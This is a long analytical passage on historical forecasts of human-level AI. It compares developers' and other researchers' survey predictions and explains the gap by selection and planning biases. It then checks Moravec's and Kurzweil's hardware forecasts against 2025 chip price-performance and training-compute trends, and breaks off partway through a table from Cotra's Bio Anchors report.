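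Goertzel and colleagues concluded that their results broadly agreed with Klein's poll and the Dartmouth vote, because all three showed that significant numbers of informed people thought AGI likely around the middle of the century. This is a fair description of Klein's poll and their own survey, but at Dartmouth only 23 of 123 people expected machines to meet the stated standard by 2056, and more than twice as many said machines never would.

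## How large was the gap between developers and other experts, and what explains it?

Public predictions, and surveys that asked both groups the same question, suggest that people working on general AI typically expected it ten to thirty years sooner than other AI researchers did. Voss said in December 2005 that AGI would arrive within ten years, while most of the voters at Dartmouth seven months later chose "more than 50 years" or "never". This contrast exaggerates the gap, because Voss was among the most optimistic developers and the Dartmouth question had a much stricter criterion.

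### The MIRI dataset

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Hardly any were in a form like "a 50% chance by 2040", so Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reduced each prediction to a single year. *AI timeline prediction data* lists his rules. He took the middle of any range, and if someone gave a date only for partial or superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged. The 95 include Armstrong's own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he had since abandoned.

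AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned-up version with 65 predictions. The group removed duplicates, survey results and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added missing ones. It also recoded each statement as the earliest year by which the person implied that human-level AI was more likely than not, so "AI will arrive in about 2045" became 2045. This method can make people look more cautious than they are, because someone who expects AI in 2030 but is only asked about 2060, and says yes, is recorded as predicting 2060.

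These are the medians for predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The AGI researchers' median was 18 years earlier than the other AI researchers'. Grace (2015) reports in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the most optimistic people in each group were about five years apart, while the least optimistic were at least sixty years apart.

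These medians are rough. A colleague of Grace's assigned people to groups mostly from his own knowledge of the field, with some help from Google searches, and six "others" are too few to support a date of 2101. The predictions were also made over a period of at least 12 years. If an AGI researcher said "in 30 years" in 2001 and an AI researcher said the same in 2012, their predicted dates would be 11 years apart even though both expected the same wait. AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers had tended to make their predictions earlier.

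Everyone in the collection had also chosen to speak publicly or had answered an interviewer. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why that favours early dates. If ten people write books about 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century, those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others may have no reason to. Wang and Potter's collection had a similar problem. It listed Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, but had no entry for Kapor, who had bet that none would.

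AI Impacts estimated the size of this bias by comparing the public predictions with surveys of similar people. The surveys gave somewhat later dates, and the group concluded that the bias makes the median public prediction too early by less than a decade.

### One question for both groups

Müller and Bostrom avoided several of these problems in their survey of 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups, at about the same time, when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Each respondent gave years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The medians were:

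| Group | Number who answered | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference attendees | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |

The people at the AGI conferences expected these machines ten years earlier than the most cited authors did, but the two groups nearly agreed on the date by which the chance would reach 10%. They disagreed more about what would happen next. The AGI attendees' median estimate was a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within 30 years of reaching this level, compared with 50% for the cited authors.

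The gap may have been larger than ten years, because nearly two thirds of the AGI attendees answered but fewer than a third of the cited authors did, and some of those who did not may have thought the whole subject was silly. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI who had spoken at the philosophy conference, replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered, 17 of them cited authors, and got three more responses. Two came from cited authors, who gave earlier dates than their group's median, but two responses are only slight evidence against a larger gap.

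The computer scientist Toby Walsh also suspected that the sample was biased toward early dates, because 72 of the 170 respondents were AGI attendees. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he put the same question to 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among the AI authors and 2065 among the robotics experts, more than twenty years after the AGI attendees' 2040. The comparison isn't exact, because Walsh asked four years later and had people choose from a list of years.

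The largest gap comes from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a blogger, conducted with 37 people in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts gives median dates of 2031 for the AGI researchers and 2062 for the other AI researchers, a difference of 31 years. But each group had fewer than about 20 people, and the interviews are also part of the MIRI dataset, so they don't independently confirm its results.

A 2018 survey shows that the gap did not depend on the term "AGI" or on how people pictured a humanlike machine. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) left out all such terms and asked when AI systems could do given percentages of the tasks that people are paid to do. They surveyed people at two mainstream AI conferences and at a joint meeting on human-level AI that included the annual AGI conference. People at the joint meeting gave significantly earlier dates and were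 more certain of them.

Voss and Goertzel gave much earlier dates than most other people who wanted to build general AI. The median participant at AGI-09 gave 2040 for a 50% chance of passing the Turing test, about 25 years after Voss's deadline. That difference accounts for most of the gap between Voss's date and those of the most cited AI authors.

### Different criteria and conditions

The wording of a question can change the answer more than any difference between groups does. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) includes two questions from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, one about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other about when they would be able to do this for every occupation. The answers should be almost the same, because occupations are made up of tasks, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report medians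 of 45 years for tasks and 120 years for occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a more recent survey in which changing the criterion moved the median by more than 69 years.

If people can give answers 75 years apart to two nearly equivalent questions, there's not much point in subtracting Voss's date from the Dartmouth voters'. He was predicting a machine that was ready to learn, while they were asked about one that could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. That difference alone could easily account for several decades of the gap.

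Using the same words for everyone reduces this problem but does not remove it, because people interpret the words differently. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) gives an example from Kruel's interviews, in which he asked about AI "roughly as good as humans". Nilsson took this to mean machines that could do around 80% of human jobs. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, took it to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as a person, and said it might not have the same capabilities. If developers generally used Wang's meaning and other researchers used Nilsson's, part of the remaining gap would also come from different definitions. Most surveys didn't let people explain what they meant, so nobody can say how large that part is.

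The conditions attached to forecasts explain less of the gap. Müller and Bostrom asked all respondents to assume only that science would continue without major disruption, and the AGI attendees still gave earlier dates. At AGI-09, the prospect of $100 billion in funding moved the dates by only a few years. Funding matters a great deal for judging Goertzel's own forecasts, though. A dataset that reduces each statement to a year omits this condition, so his "if we get the money" forecast looks the same as Voss's unconditional one.

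### The selection effect

People who think human-level AI is close have more reason to spend their careers on it than people who think it is a century away. Developers would therefore be more optimistic than other experts even if everyone reasoned well and had the same information. Grace found it hard to imagine that this selection effect played no part.

A toy example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose all AI researchers guess how many years remain until human-level AI. Their guesses are unbiased, with a median of 40 years, and their logarithms are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.7. Since e^0.7 is about 2, roughly two thirds of the guesses lie between 20 and 80 years. Now suppose the most optimistic fifth become developers.

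The median developer is then at the 10th percentile of all researchers, halfway through the bottom fifth. On a normal distribution that is 1.28 standard deviations below the middle, so the developers' median is

40 × e^(−1.28 × 0.7) ≈ 16 years

The median for the other four fifths is at the 60th percentile, or about 48 years. In 2005 the median date would have been 2021 for developers and 2053 for everyone else, a gap of 32 years, even though nobody in the example knows more than anyone else or is fooling themselves.

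The sorting is less strict in practice, because people also choose careers for the salary, the supervisor and what they are good at. If the correlation between a person's optimism (measured on the same logarithmic scale) and their keenness to join is only 0.5, and the keenest fifth join, the medians are about 25 years for developers and 45 for the others. That 20-year gap is close to the 18-year gap in the MIRI dataset.

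Starting a company probably takes more optimism than attending a conference. If only the most optimistic one in a hundred started companies, their median guess would be less than seven years, which is about what Voss and Goertzel expected for their own projects. I wouldn't rely on the exact figure, since it depends on how the most extreme guesses are distributed, but we should expect a few very early dates in any field where people disagree this much.

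AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* points out that most of the distortion should be in the smaller group. In the example, when the optimists leave, the median of the remaining researchers rises by only 8 years, from 40 to 48, while the developers' median is 24 years below the original median. AI Impacts thought the bias among AGI researchers was probably no larger than the observed gap of about two decades.

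The example assumes that the typical researcher is right. If the whole field were too pessimistic, the same sorting would lead the people with the best guesses to work on AGI. Selection can therefore explain why developers disagreed with their colleagues, but we can't use it to determine who was wrong.

### Overruns and fundraising

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when similar projects have run late. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, cite research suggesting that managers are often quite good at estimating how long a project will take, as long as they aren't directly involved in it.

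Voss and Goertzel were both developing AI at their own companies, and both predicted earlier dates for those companies than for the field. The field can't reach human-level AI later than its fastest company does, so their dates for the field must include some allowance for setbacks that their dates for their companies lacked.

An ordinary overrun would not close the gap, however. Armstrong and Sotala note that release dates for video games are often too optimistic but not usually ridiculous, even though games involve plenty of creative work. If Goertzel's project had taken twice the five years he gave it in early 2007, it would have finished in 2017, still decades before most academics expected human-level AI.

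The larger disagreement was about what kind of work remained. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which takes labour and money, from insight, which takes new ideas. People can predict grind fairly well because they have done similar work before. In his schedule, Goertzel treated most of the remaining work as grind, while McCarthy thought the field needed fundamental new ideas. If McCarthy was right, Goertzel's plan left out necessary work, which is a different mistake from underestimating the work it included.

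The usual remedy for the planning fallacy is to look up how long similar projects took. Governments do this for roads and railways, and add the typical overrun to the estimate. Nobody could do this for AGI, because nobody had finished an AGI project. Goertzel's earlier attempt, Webmind, had failed, so there was no completion time to use.

The need to raise money could also have led developers to give earlier dates. If it did, they should have given later dates when they had nothing to gain. The evidence for this is thin. AGI conference attendees who answered Müller and Bostrom anonymously gave a median of 2040, compared with 2033 for AGI researchers' public statements. But participants at AGI-09 also said 2040, and their answers were not anonymous. The AGI researchers in Kruel's interviews said 2031. Futurists had no AGI projects to fund and named dates just as early, although some were selling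 books.

These comparisons suggest that fundraising widened the typical gap by a few years at most. They are less useful for judging company heads, who had the most to gain and whose private estimates nobody recorded.

### Did the developers know more?

Grace took seriously the possibility that developers expected AGI sooner because they were closer to the work and could see progress that others had not heard about. If so, outsiders should give developers' forecasts more weight than anyone else's, whereas selection and the planning fallacy are reasons to discount them.

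She tried to separate the explanations by how each would affect the distribution of predictions. The planning fallacy should shorten all the predicted waits by a similar fraction. Selection should make the AGI researchers look like the optimistic end of the AI researchers. Better information should rule out some dates or narrow the range. She found that all three would produce similar graphs and roughly fitted the data.

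In a 2018 survey, attendees of the meeting on human-level AI were more certain than other researchers. Better information could explain this, but optimistic people may simply be more confident.

Müller and Bostrom's results count against the idea that the AGI attendees gave early dates because they knew about a promising method. They asked which approaches would contribute most to human-level machines, and 46% of the AGI attendees chose whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), while none of the most cited authors did. If the idea were right, people who favoured different methods should have given different dates, but Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the two answers.

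Walsh also questioned 548 readers of a news article about a poker program that had beaten some of the world's best players. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2039, almost the same as the AGI attendees' date. These readers had just read about an AI success and were probably more interested in AI than most people. But they can't have had inside knowledge, so an early date doesn't by itself show that a forecaster has it.

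People may also know more about their field's past than its future. The economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own specialities had progressed towards human ability over the previous twenty years. According to AI Impacts, about half of the answers were between 5% and 10%. At that pace, reaching human ability would take 200 years or more, far longer than such experts estimate when asked for a date. The 2016 survey included similar questions and did not appear to find such long waits, so Hanson's result may be partly due to his tiny sample.

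### Armstrong and Sotala's experts

Armstrong and Sotala doubted that anyone had useful expertise in predicting dates. Research on expert judgement suggests that people become good at a task when it repeats, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they soon learn whether they were right. Someone predicting human-level AI gets no such feedback.

Armstrong and Sotala divided the 95 dated predictions into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. The experts often disagreed with each other by more than fifty years. Graphs of how far ahead each group placed AI looked almost identical, and both resembled the graph for 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts showed no sign of predicting better than the non-experts.

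The comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. In 2016 Katja Grace noticed that the public data had no column showing who was an expert. As she explains in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the comparison was apparently based on a column that recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. One of the entries was "expert authority", which covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. Experts who offered a model or an argument were counted as non-experts. Goertzel was among them, while Kurzweil, Moravec and three others were in both groups.

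Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about the coding. He pointed out that their other evidence still held: experts contradicted each other, many old predictions had failed, and there was no feedback. This is fair, but the result that no longer held was the one most relevant to developers. The groups looked quite different once AI Impacts had sorted people by what they worked on.

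### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala also examined the old joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. They found that 21 of the 62 "expert" predictions (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%) placed it 16 to 25 years ahead. They suggested that researchers choose such dates because a date about twenty years away makes their work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong during their careers. They found little support for a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the person's expected death.

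The mistake with the column affects the split into 34% and 39%, but not the overall cluster. After Grace's correction, Armstrong counted again using AI Impacts' groups and a slightly wider range:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

He warned that the data were very sparse, but thought every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. This preference was twice as common among AGI researchers as among other AI researchers, so it may partly reflect who goes into AGI. AI Impacts considered the evidence for a cluster around 20 years weak, and found little evidence that a bias had caused it.

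The cluster of predictions around twenty years is also missing from the Dartmouth vote, where only three of 123 people chose 11 to 25 years. This fits Armstrong and Sotala's suggestion that people predict such dates to make their work sound relevant or to interest a reader, since the voters had no need to do either. It fits equally well with the possibility that people who expect AI in about twenty years are the most likely to talk about it.

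Neither account fits Voss or Goertzel's dates for Novamente well. Both men named years close enough that anyone could check the forecasts while the two were still working. Someone who wanted credit without risk would have done better to choose later dates.

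## Did hardware develop as forecast, and was it what AI needed?

Computing became cheaper roughly as fast as Moravec had predicted and much more slowly than Kurzweil had. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 10¹⁴ simple operations per second, which matches Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and is a hundredth of Kurzweil's. Highly capable AI arrived anyway, largely because companies spent billions of dollars on training neural networks, a cost that the hardware extrapolations had mostly left out.

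### The end of faster clocks

The way chips improved was changing just as Kurzweil's book came out. Through the 1990s, manufacturers had raised both the number of transistors on a processor and its clock speed, the number of cycles it runs per second. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz (billion cycles per second) in November 2004, a month after the company cancelled a 4-gigahertz version. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6 gigahertz. If clock speeds had doubled every two years, they would have reached nearly 4,000 gigahertz.

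The obstacle was heat. A transistor's power use is proportional to its capacitance (roughly, how much charge it has to move), to the clock speed, and to the square of the voltage. Until then engineers had shrunk everything together. When they made a transistor 0.7 times as long and wide, its capacitance and voltage also fell to 0.7 times their old values, and the clock could run 1/0.7 times as fast. The power per transistor, as a fraction of its old value, was therefore

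0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7) ≈ 0.5

The smaller transistor also took up half the area. Each square millimetre of chip gave off as much heat as before, although it held twice as many transistors and they switched 40% faster.

By about 2004 engineers could hardly lower the voltage further, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when switched off. Without the 0.7² in the formula, power per transistor stays the same while the area halves, so each new generation would have produced twice as much heat per square millimetre. Manufacturers stopped pursuing higher clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip.

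The total number of operations per second kept growing, but the operations had to run side by side. This does not help a program in which each step depends on the result of the one before. It suits video games, because a computer can work out the colours of a million pixels independently, and graphics processors (GPUs) had many simple processing units for this purpose. Neural networks happened to need similar arithmetic. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by the strengths of its connections and adds up the results, and thousands of units can do this at once. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used two gaming GPUs to train AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs. AlexNet won the field's main image competition by a wide margin.

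The growth after 2005 therefore helped some kinds of AI more than others. A program that works through a long chain of logical steps, the kind McCarthy wanted, gained much less from a GPU than a neural network did.

### What $1,000 buys

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI and computing, has estimated the average performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter since 2023. Chips can do more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits, which are less precise. To compare chips fairly, Epoch multiplies the operations per second by the number of bits. By the end of 2025, $1,000 bought 1.4 × 10¹⁵ of these "bit-operations" per second. Dividing by 16, 8 or 4 gives the approximate number of operations per second on 16-, 8- or 4-bit numbers.

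Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic needs a separate calculation because AI chips do it on different, slower circuits. Nvidia's H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025 and could do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* puts the gain from switching from 32-bit arithmetic to the special 16-bit circuits at about tenfold, which implies that the H100 could do roughly 4 × 10¹² 32-bit operations per second for each $1,000. Gaming cards are much better value for 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's RTX 5070 went on sale in 2025 at $549 and does about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second, or nearly 6 × 10¹³ for each $1,000.

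| Precision | Operations per second for $1,000 | Relative to Moravec's 10¹⁴ | Relative to Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 3.5 times as many | 1/30 |
| 8-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 times as many | 1/60 |
| 16-bit | 9 × 10¹³ | about equal | 1/110 |
| 32-bit, gaming card | 6 × 10¹³ | 0.6 times as many | 1/180 |
| 32-bit, H100 | 4 × 10¹² | 1/25 | 1/2,500 |

These are peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach, and Epoch's prices leave out the rest of the computer. Google's TPU v6e chip looks about two and a half times better than the average, but Epoch priced it at Google's cost to have it made, which excludes the kind of profit included in Nvidia's prices.

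The choice of which row to compare with the forecasts is debatable. Moravec counted instructions on general-purpose computers, which are closest to 32-bit operations. But in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) assumed that computers would mostly do neural-network calculations, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. The low-precision rows are therefore a fair comparison for his forecast, and on those rows he was still wrong by a factor of 30 to 110.

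In 2025, hardware was five to seven years behind Kurzweil's schedule. If $1,000 had bought 10¹⁰ operations per second in 2005 and twice as many each year, it would have reached the actual 2025 level in about 2018 for 16-bit operations and about 2020 for 4-bit operations. At the recent rate of improvement, reaching 10¹⁶ will take longer than that gap, another eight to twelve years, because computing has been getting cheaper more slowly than Kurzweil expected.

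That comparison uses the 2025 date from Kurzweil's chart. He had brought the date forward to about 2020, partly by assuming specialised chips like those in the table. Measured against the earlier date, the hardware was about five years late at the end of 2025 and still far too slow.

Kurzweil's later figures show a similar gap. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he calculated that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023, the last year in his chart, as in 2005, after inflation. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in 18 years. He had based his schedule on yearly doubling, which would have multiplied computing per dollar by more than 250,000. He nevertheless wrote that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

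Moravec did much better. In 1998 he expected 10¹⁴ instructions per second for $1,000 in the 2020s, and in 2004 he said by about 2030. Low-precision chips reached that performance per dollar by about the end of 2025, and gaming cards came within a factor of two at 32 bits. His forecast had earlier looked slightly too optimistic. Grace (2015) estimated that a billion operations per second cost about $3, when Moravec's graph implied about $1. According to AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, by 2009 Moravec had moved his forecast to 20 or 30 years ahead, apparently because he thought prices had been falling more slowly since 1990. AI Impacts knew of no evidence for this slowdown, and his original forecast turned out more accurate than the revised one.

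### How fast prices fell

The measured doubling times for performance per dollar are mostly a little over two years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives 2.1 years for GPUs used in machine learning. Its *Trends in GPU price-performance* includes AI Impacts' estimate of 2.32 years for ordinary processors and another estimate of 4.4 years. Performance per dollar doubled faster, every 1.7 years, among AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025.

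Progress was also uneven. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Extrapolating from either period would have given a very different date for 10¹⁶.

Speed improved faster than value for money because chips became more expensive. Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so it is 37 times better value. Under "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, speed doubles about every 13 months. That is close to Kurzweil's figure, but the law does not account for price.

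Some of the improvement in AI chips will also be hard to repeat. Epoch AI reports that the raw speed of GPUs grew by only about 20% a year, with further gains from lower precision and from circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at once. Neural networks tolerate low precision well, but manufacturers have already gone from 32 bits to 4, which leaves little room for further reductions.

The forecasts for supercomputers, whose buyers could spend more to offset slower progress, were closer. Kurzweil expected them to reach 10¹⁶ operations per second around 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in November 2011. Legg expected 10¹⁸ by 2020, and the American machine Frontier reached it in 2022. By then AI companies were building larger machines for low-precision work. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, such as the one xAI assembled in Memphis in 2024, can do about 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second at peak,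 ten times Kurzweil's upper estimate for a detailed copy of a brain.

Memory fell further behind. Moravec had observed that computers always had about one megabyte of memory for each million instructions per second, and he expected that to continue. By his rule, the H100 would need about a million gigabytes, but it has 80. Epoch found that the memory capacity and bandwidth of machine-learning chips doubled only about every four years, so fast chips often have to wait for data.

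Kurzweil expected enough memory to hold everything a person knows, 10¹³ bits or 1,250 gigabytes, to cost $1,000 by around 2018. In early 2025 it still cost several thousand dollars. Moravec's estimate of the brain's memory was 80 times larger, so by his standard the memory for a human-level machine would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, though the processors cost only about $1,000. Memory became more expensive in 2026 because demand from AI data centres made it scarce.

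### The cost of training

The 2005 extrapolations compared the speed of a computer with the speed of a brain. But a neural network needs training before it can do anything useful, and training takes far more computation than answering a question afterwards.

A computer running at Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, 10¹⁴ operations per second, does about 10²³ operations in 32 years. OpenAI used about that many to train GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020. PaLM, a model Google trained two years later, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. A single computer would have needed about 800 years to train PaLM at Moravec's speed, or eight years at Kurzweil's. Google trained it much sooner by using thousands of chips at once.

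Moravec had described this arrangement in 1998. He expected factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, to process large sets of training examples under human supervision. The manufacturer would then copy the results into any number of robots with cheaper processors. He gave speech recognition as an early example. Sphinx II, a program that Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, learned to recognise words from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers.

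This weakens Moravec's argument that nobody would use an expensive supercomputer to imitate one cheap human, because a company can afford an enormous computer for training if it then sells millions of copies of the result. He seems to have had both ideas without seeing that the second undermined the first, and his dates still depended on when a $1,000 machine would match the brain.

His $1,000 threshold was also very strict for a machine that would do a person's job. AI Impacts calculated that a $1,000 "brain" working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost 16 cents an hour and could earn at least several hundred times that. An employer might therefore be willing to pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for it.

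Spending on training grew much faster than chips became cheaper. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives Epoch's estimate that training compute was growing 3.6-fold a year. Performance per dollar grew about 1.49-fold a year, so the remaining growth of about 2.4-fold a year must have come mainly from larger budgets and longer training runs. The post also reports that better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year.

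| Source of growth | Factor per year | Factor over five years | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 1.49 | 7 | 17% |
| Larger budgets and longer training | 2.4 | 80 | 37% |
| Better algorithms | 3.0 | 240 | 46% |
| All three | 10.7 | 140,000 | 100% |

The shares are based on the logarithms of the factors, because the factors multiply. They are rough because the estimates cover slightly different periods and the price figure averages all AI chips, including those not used for training.

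Price-performance, the trend that Moravec and Kurzweil projected, accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute, and only about a sixth of the total growth once better algorithms are included. Kurzweil expected spending on computing to rise, but only tenfold between 2005 and 2030, and his figure was for the whole world's spending rather than one project's. A company that spends $1 billion on chips for one project buys a million times as much computing as someone who spends $1,000, which more than makes up for a hundredfold shortfall in price-performance.

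### The route that worked

Kurzweil expected engineers to get the software for human-level AI mainly from models of the brain's regions, while Voss and Goertzel each planned for their teams to design and connect a list of mental components. The systems that became widely useful came from a simpler procedure. Engineers set up a large neural network with random connection strengths, give it a passage of text, and have it predict the next word. A learning algorithm then changes each connection slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of words, the network has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning that nobody programmed into it. Companies then train it further on examples of good answers and on tasks where a computer can check the result.

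The brain inspired neural networks, and some researchers regard deep learning as partly a form of reverse engineering, though not the form Kurzweil had in mind. In 2001 he noted that most neural networks used simplified models of neurons, and he was encouraged that some researchers had begun to use much more detailed ones. The networks that succeeded still have very simple units. Their designers did not need a working model of the whole brain, which scientists still lacked in 2026, so the step that had determined Kurzweil's date turned out to be unnecessary.

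Kurzweil had also described something closer to what happened. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that engineers could combine "massively parallel neural nets" with other methods and train them to understand language and written documents. He expected computers to read on their own by the second decade of the century, after which people could have them read all of the world's literature. But he then called reverse-engineering the brain "the most compelling scenario", and he developed that scenario in detail in 2005.

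At the 2006 Dartmouth conference, Osindero spoke about more powerful neural networks and Norvig about using huge amounts of web text. These turned out to be two of the main ingredients of later AI, along with GPUs. Few people seem to have thought of combining them on a large scale, and nobody could have tested the idea properly on the computers of 2006. Legg came closest among the developers, because he bet on faster computers and better layered networks.

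Kurzweil's later explanation of AI's progress differs from his forecast. In the introduction to his 2024 book, he credits AI's breakthroughs to algorithmic innovations and "the emergence of big data", and says cheaper computing underlies both.

### The case for watching computing power

Forecasters who extrapolated hardware could reasonably claim to have picked the right variable, even if they misjudged the details. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) wrote that growing computer power "paced" the arrival of intelligent machines. Epoch AI notes that researchers had proposed many of the successful algorithms and network designs decades earlier, but could not make them competitive until they had more computing power. For example, training by adjusting connections layer by layer was well known in the 1980s.

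Researchers later found that a network's prediction errors fall along a smooth curve as its size, training data and training compute increase together. These "scaling laws" held over many factors of ten. McCarthy had said that more of the same, including bigger neural networks, would not produce human-level AI. He was right that the field needed new ideas, but he greatly underestimated what larger networks could do.

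It is hard to say that computing deserves most of the credit, because hardware and algorithms can each affect the other. Legg argued in 2009 that researchers with faster computers try more ideas and find better algorithms, so some of the 46% for algorithms is an indirect effect of hardware. Better algorithms also persuaded companies to buy more chips, so some of the growth in hardware could be an effect of algorithms. The table shows how much each factor grew, but not what would have happened without growth in one of them.

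Running only the methods of 2005 on a modern computer would be a fairer test of how much hardware mattered. Nobody has done this for AI as a whole, but it is hard to believe that Cyc's hand-entered facts or Novamente's reasoning rules would have become a capable assistant on 100,000 GPUs. The hardware forecasters were right that a lack of computing power was holding AI back, though they had less reason to be confident about which program would use that power well.

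### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that nobody should predict when human-level AI will arrive by comparing computers with brains. He wrote the essay as a dialogue with imagined versions of several forecasters, including Moravec. He was also criticising his younger self, who in 1999 had called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself beyond human level.

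He says the date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available in each year
- how much people know about building minds in each year
- how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge

Forecasters can plot the computing power available over time, but they can barely measure knowledge of how to build AI, and they know almost nothing about how much computing power AI would need at each level of knowledge. The amount needed falls as knowledge improves, and AI arrives when the rising amount available meets it. The brain's speed is at best a single point on the curve of computing power needed, for a mind that evolution built by very different means. Yudkowsky compares a forecaster who relies on it to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there.

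Yudkowsky's main analogy uses electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that brains and computers use energy in very different ways. He argues that brains and computers also use computation in very different ways, and that people take comparisons of computing power more seriously only because they know less about how each uses it.

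He gives the slowness of neurons as a reason to expect such differences. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can do only around 100 steps in a row when it recognises something quickly. It makes up for this by having billions of neurons work at once. A computer can take billions of steps in a row every second. A well-designed program may therefore need little computation for some tasks that take the brain a great deal.

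The analogy is less convincing than the three factors. Defenders of brain comparisons replied that power consumption would be a sensible measure if AI improved whenever engineers used more power in some meaningful way, and if machines had shown insect-like abilities at insect-like power levels. Moravec's history of robot vision was evidence of this kind for computing. Scaling laws later provided much better evidence, but they relate computing to prediction errors and don't show how low the errors must be before a machine can do a person's job.

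Yudkowsky also seems unfair to Moravec, his main example. He imagines Moravec saying in 1988 that strong AI will arrive around 2010, when supercomputers reach 10¹³ operations per second. In Moravec's own account of that period, he had already concluded that even an AI supercomputer was unlikely, and he predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. The absence of strong AI in 2010 is therefore not much evidence against the forecast Moravec says he made.

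The objection applies better to Kurzweil. The computers he forecast did not arrive on time, the brain models he expected were not available, and AI advanced by another route with budgets about a million times larger than his $1,000. He expected prices to fall faster than they did, underestimated how much a company would spend, and was probably mistaken about what the software would require. If AI passes a demanding Turing test near 2029, his hardware calculation will not explain why, because his errors about prices and spending happened to be in opposite directions.

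### Cotra's estimate of training compute

In a 2020 draft report often called "Bio Anchors", Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy tried to correct the omission of training. She forecast when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This criterion differs from Kurzweil's Turing test and Moravec's robots.

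As Epoch AI explains, Cotra began with six ways of estimating how much computation such training would take with the methods of 2020:

| Basis for the estimate | Central estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-like network trained on short tasks | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
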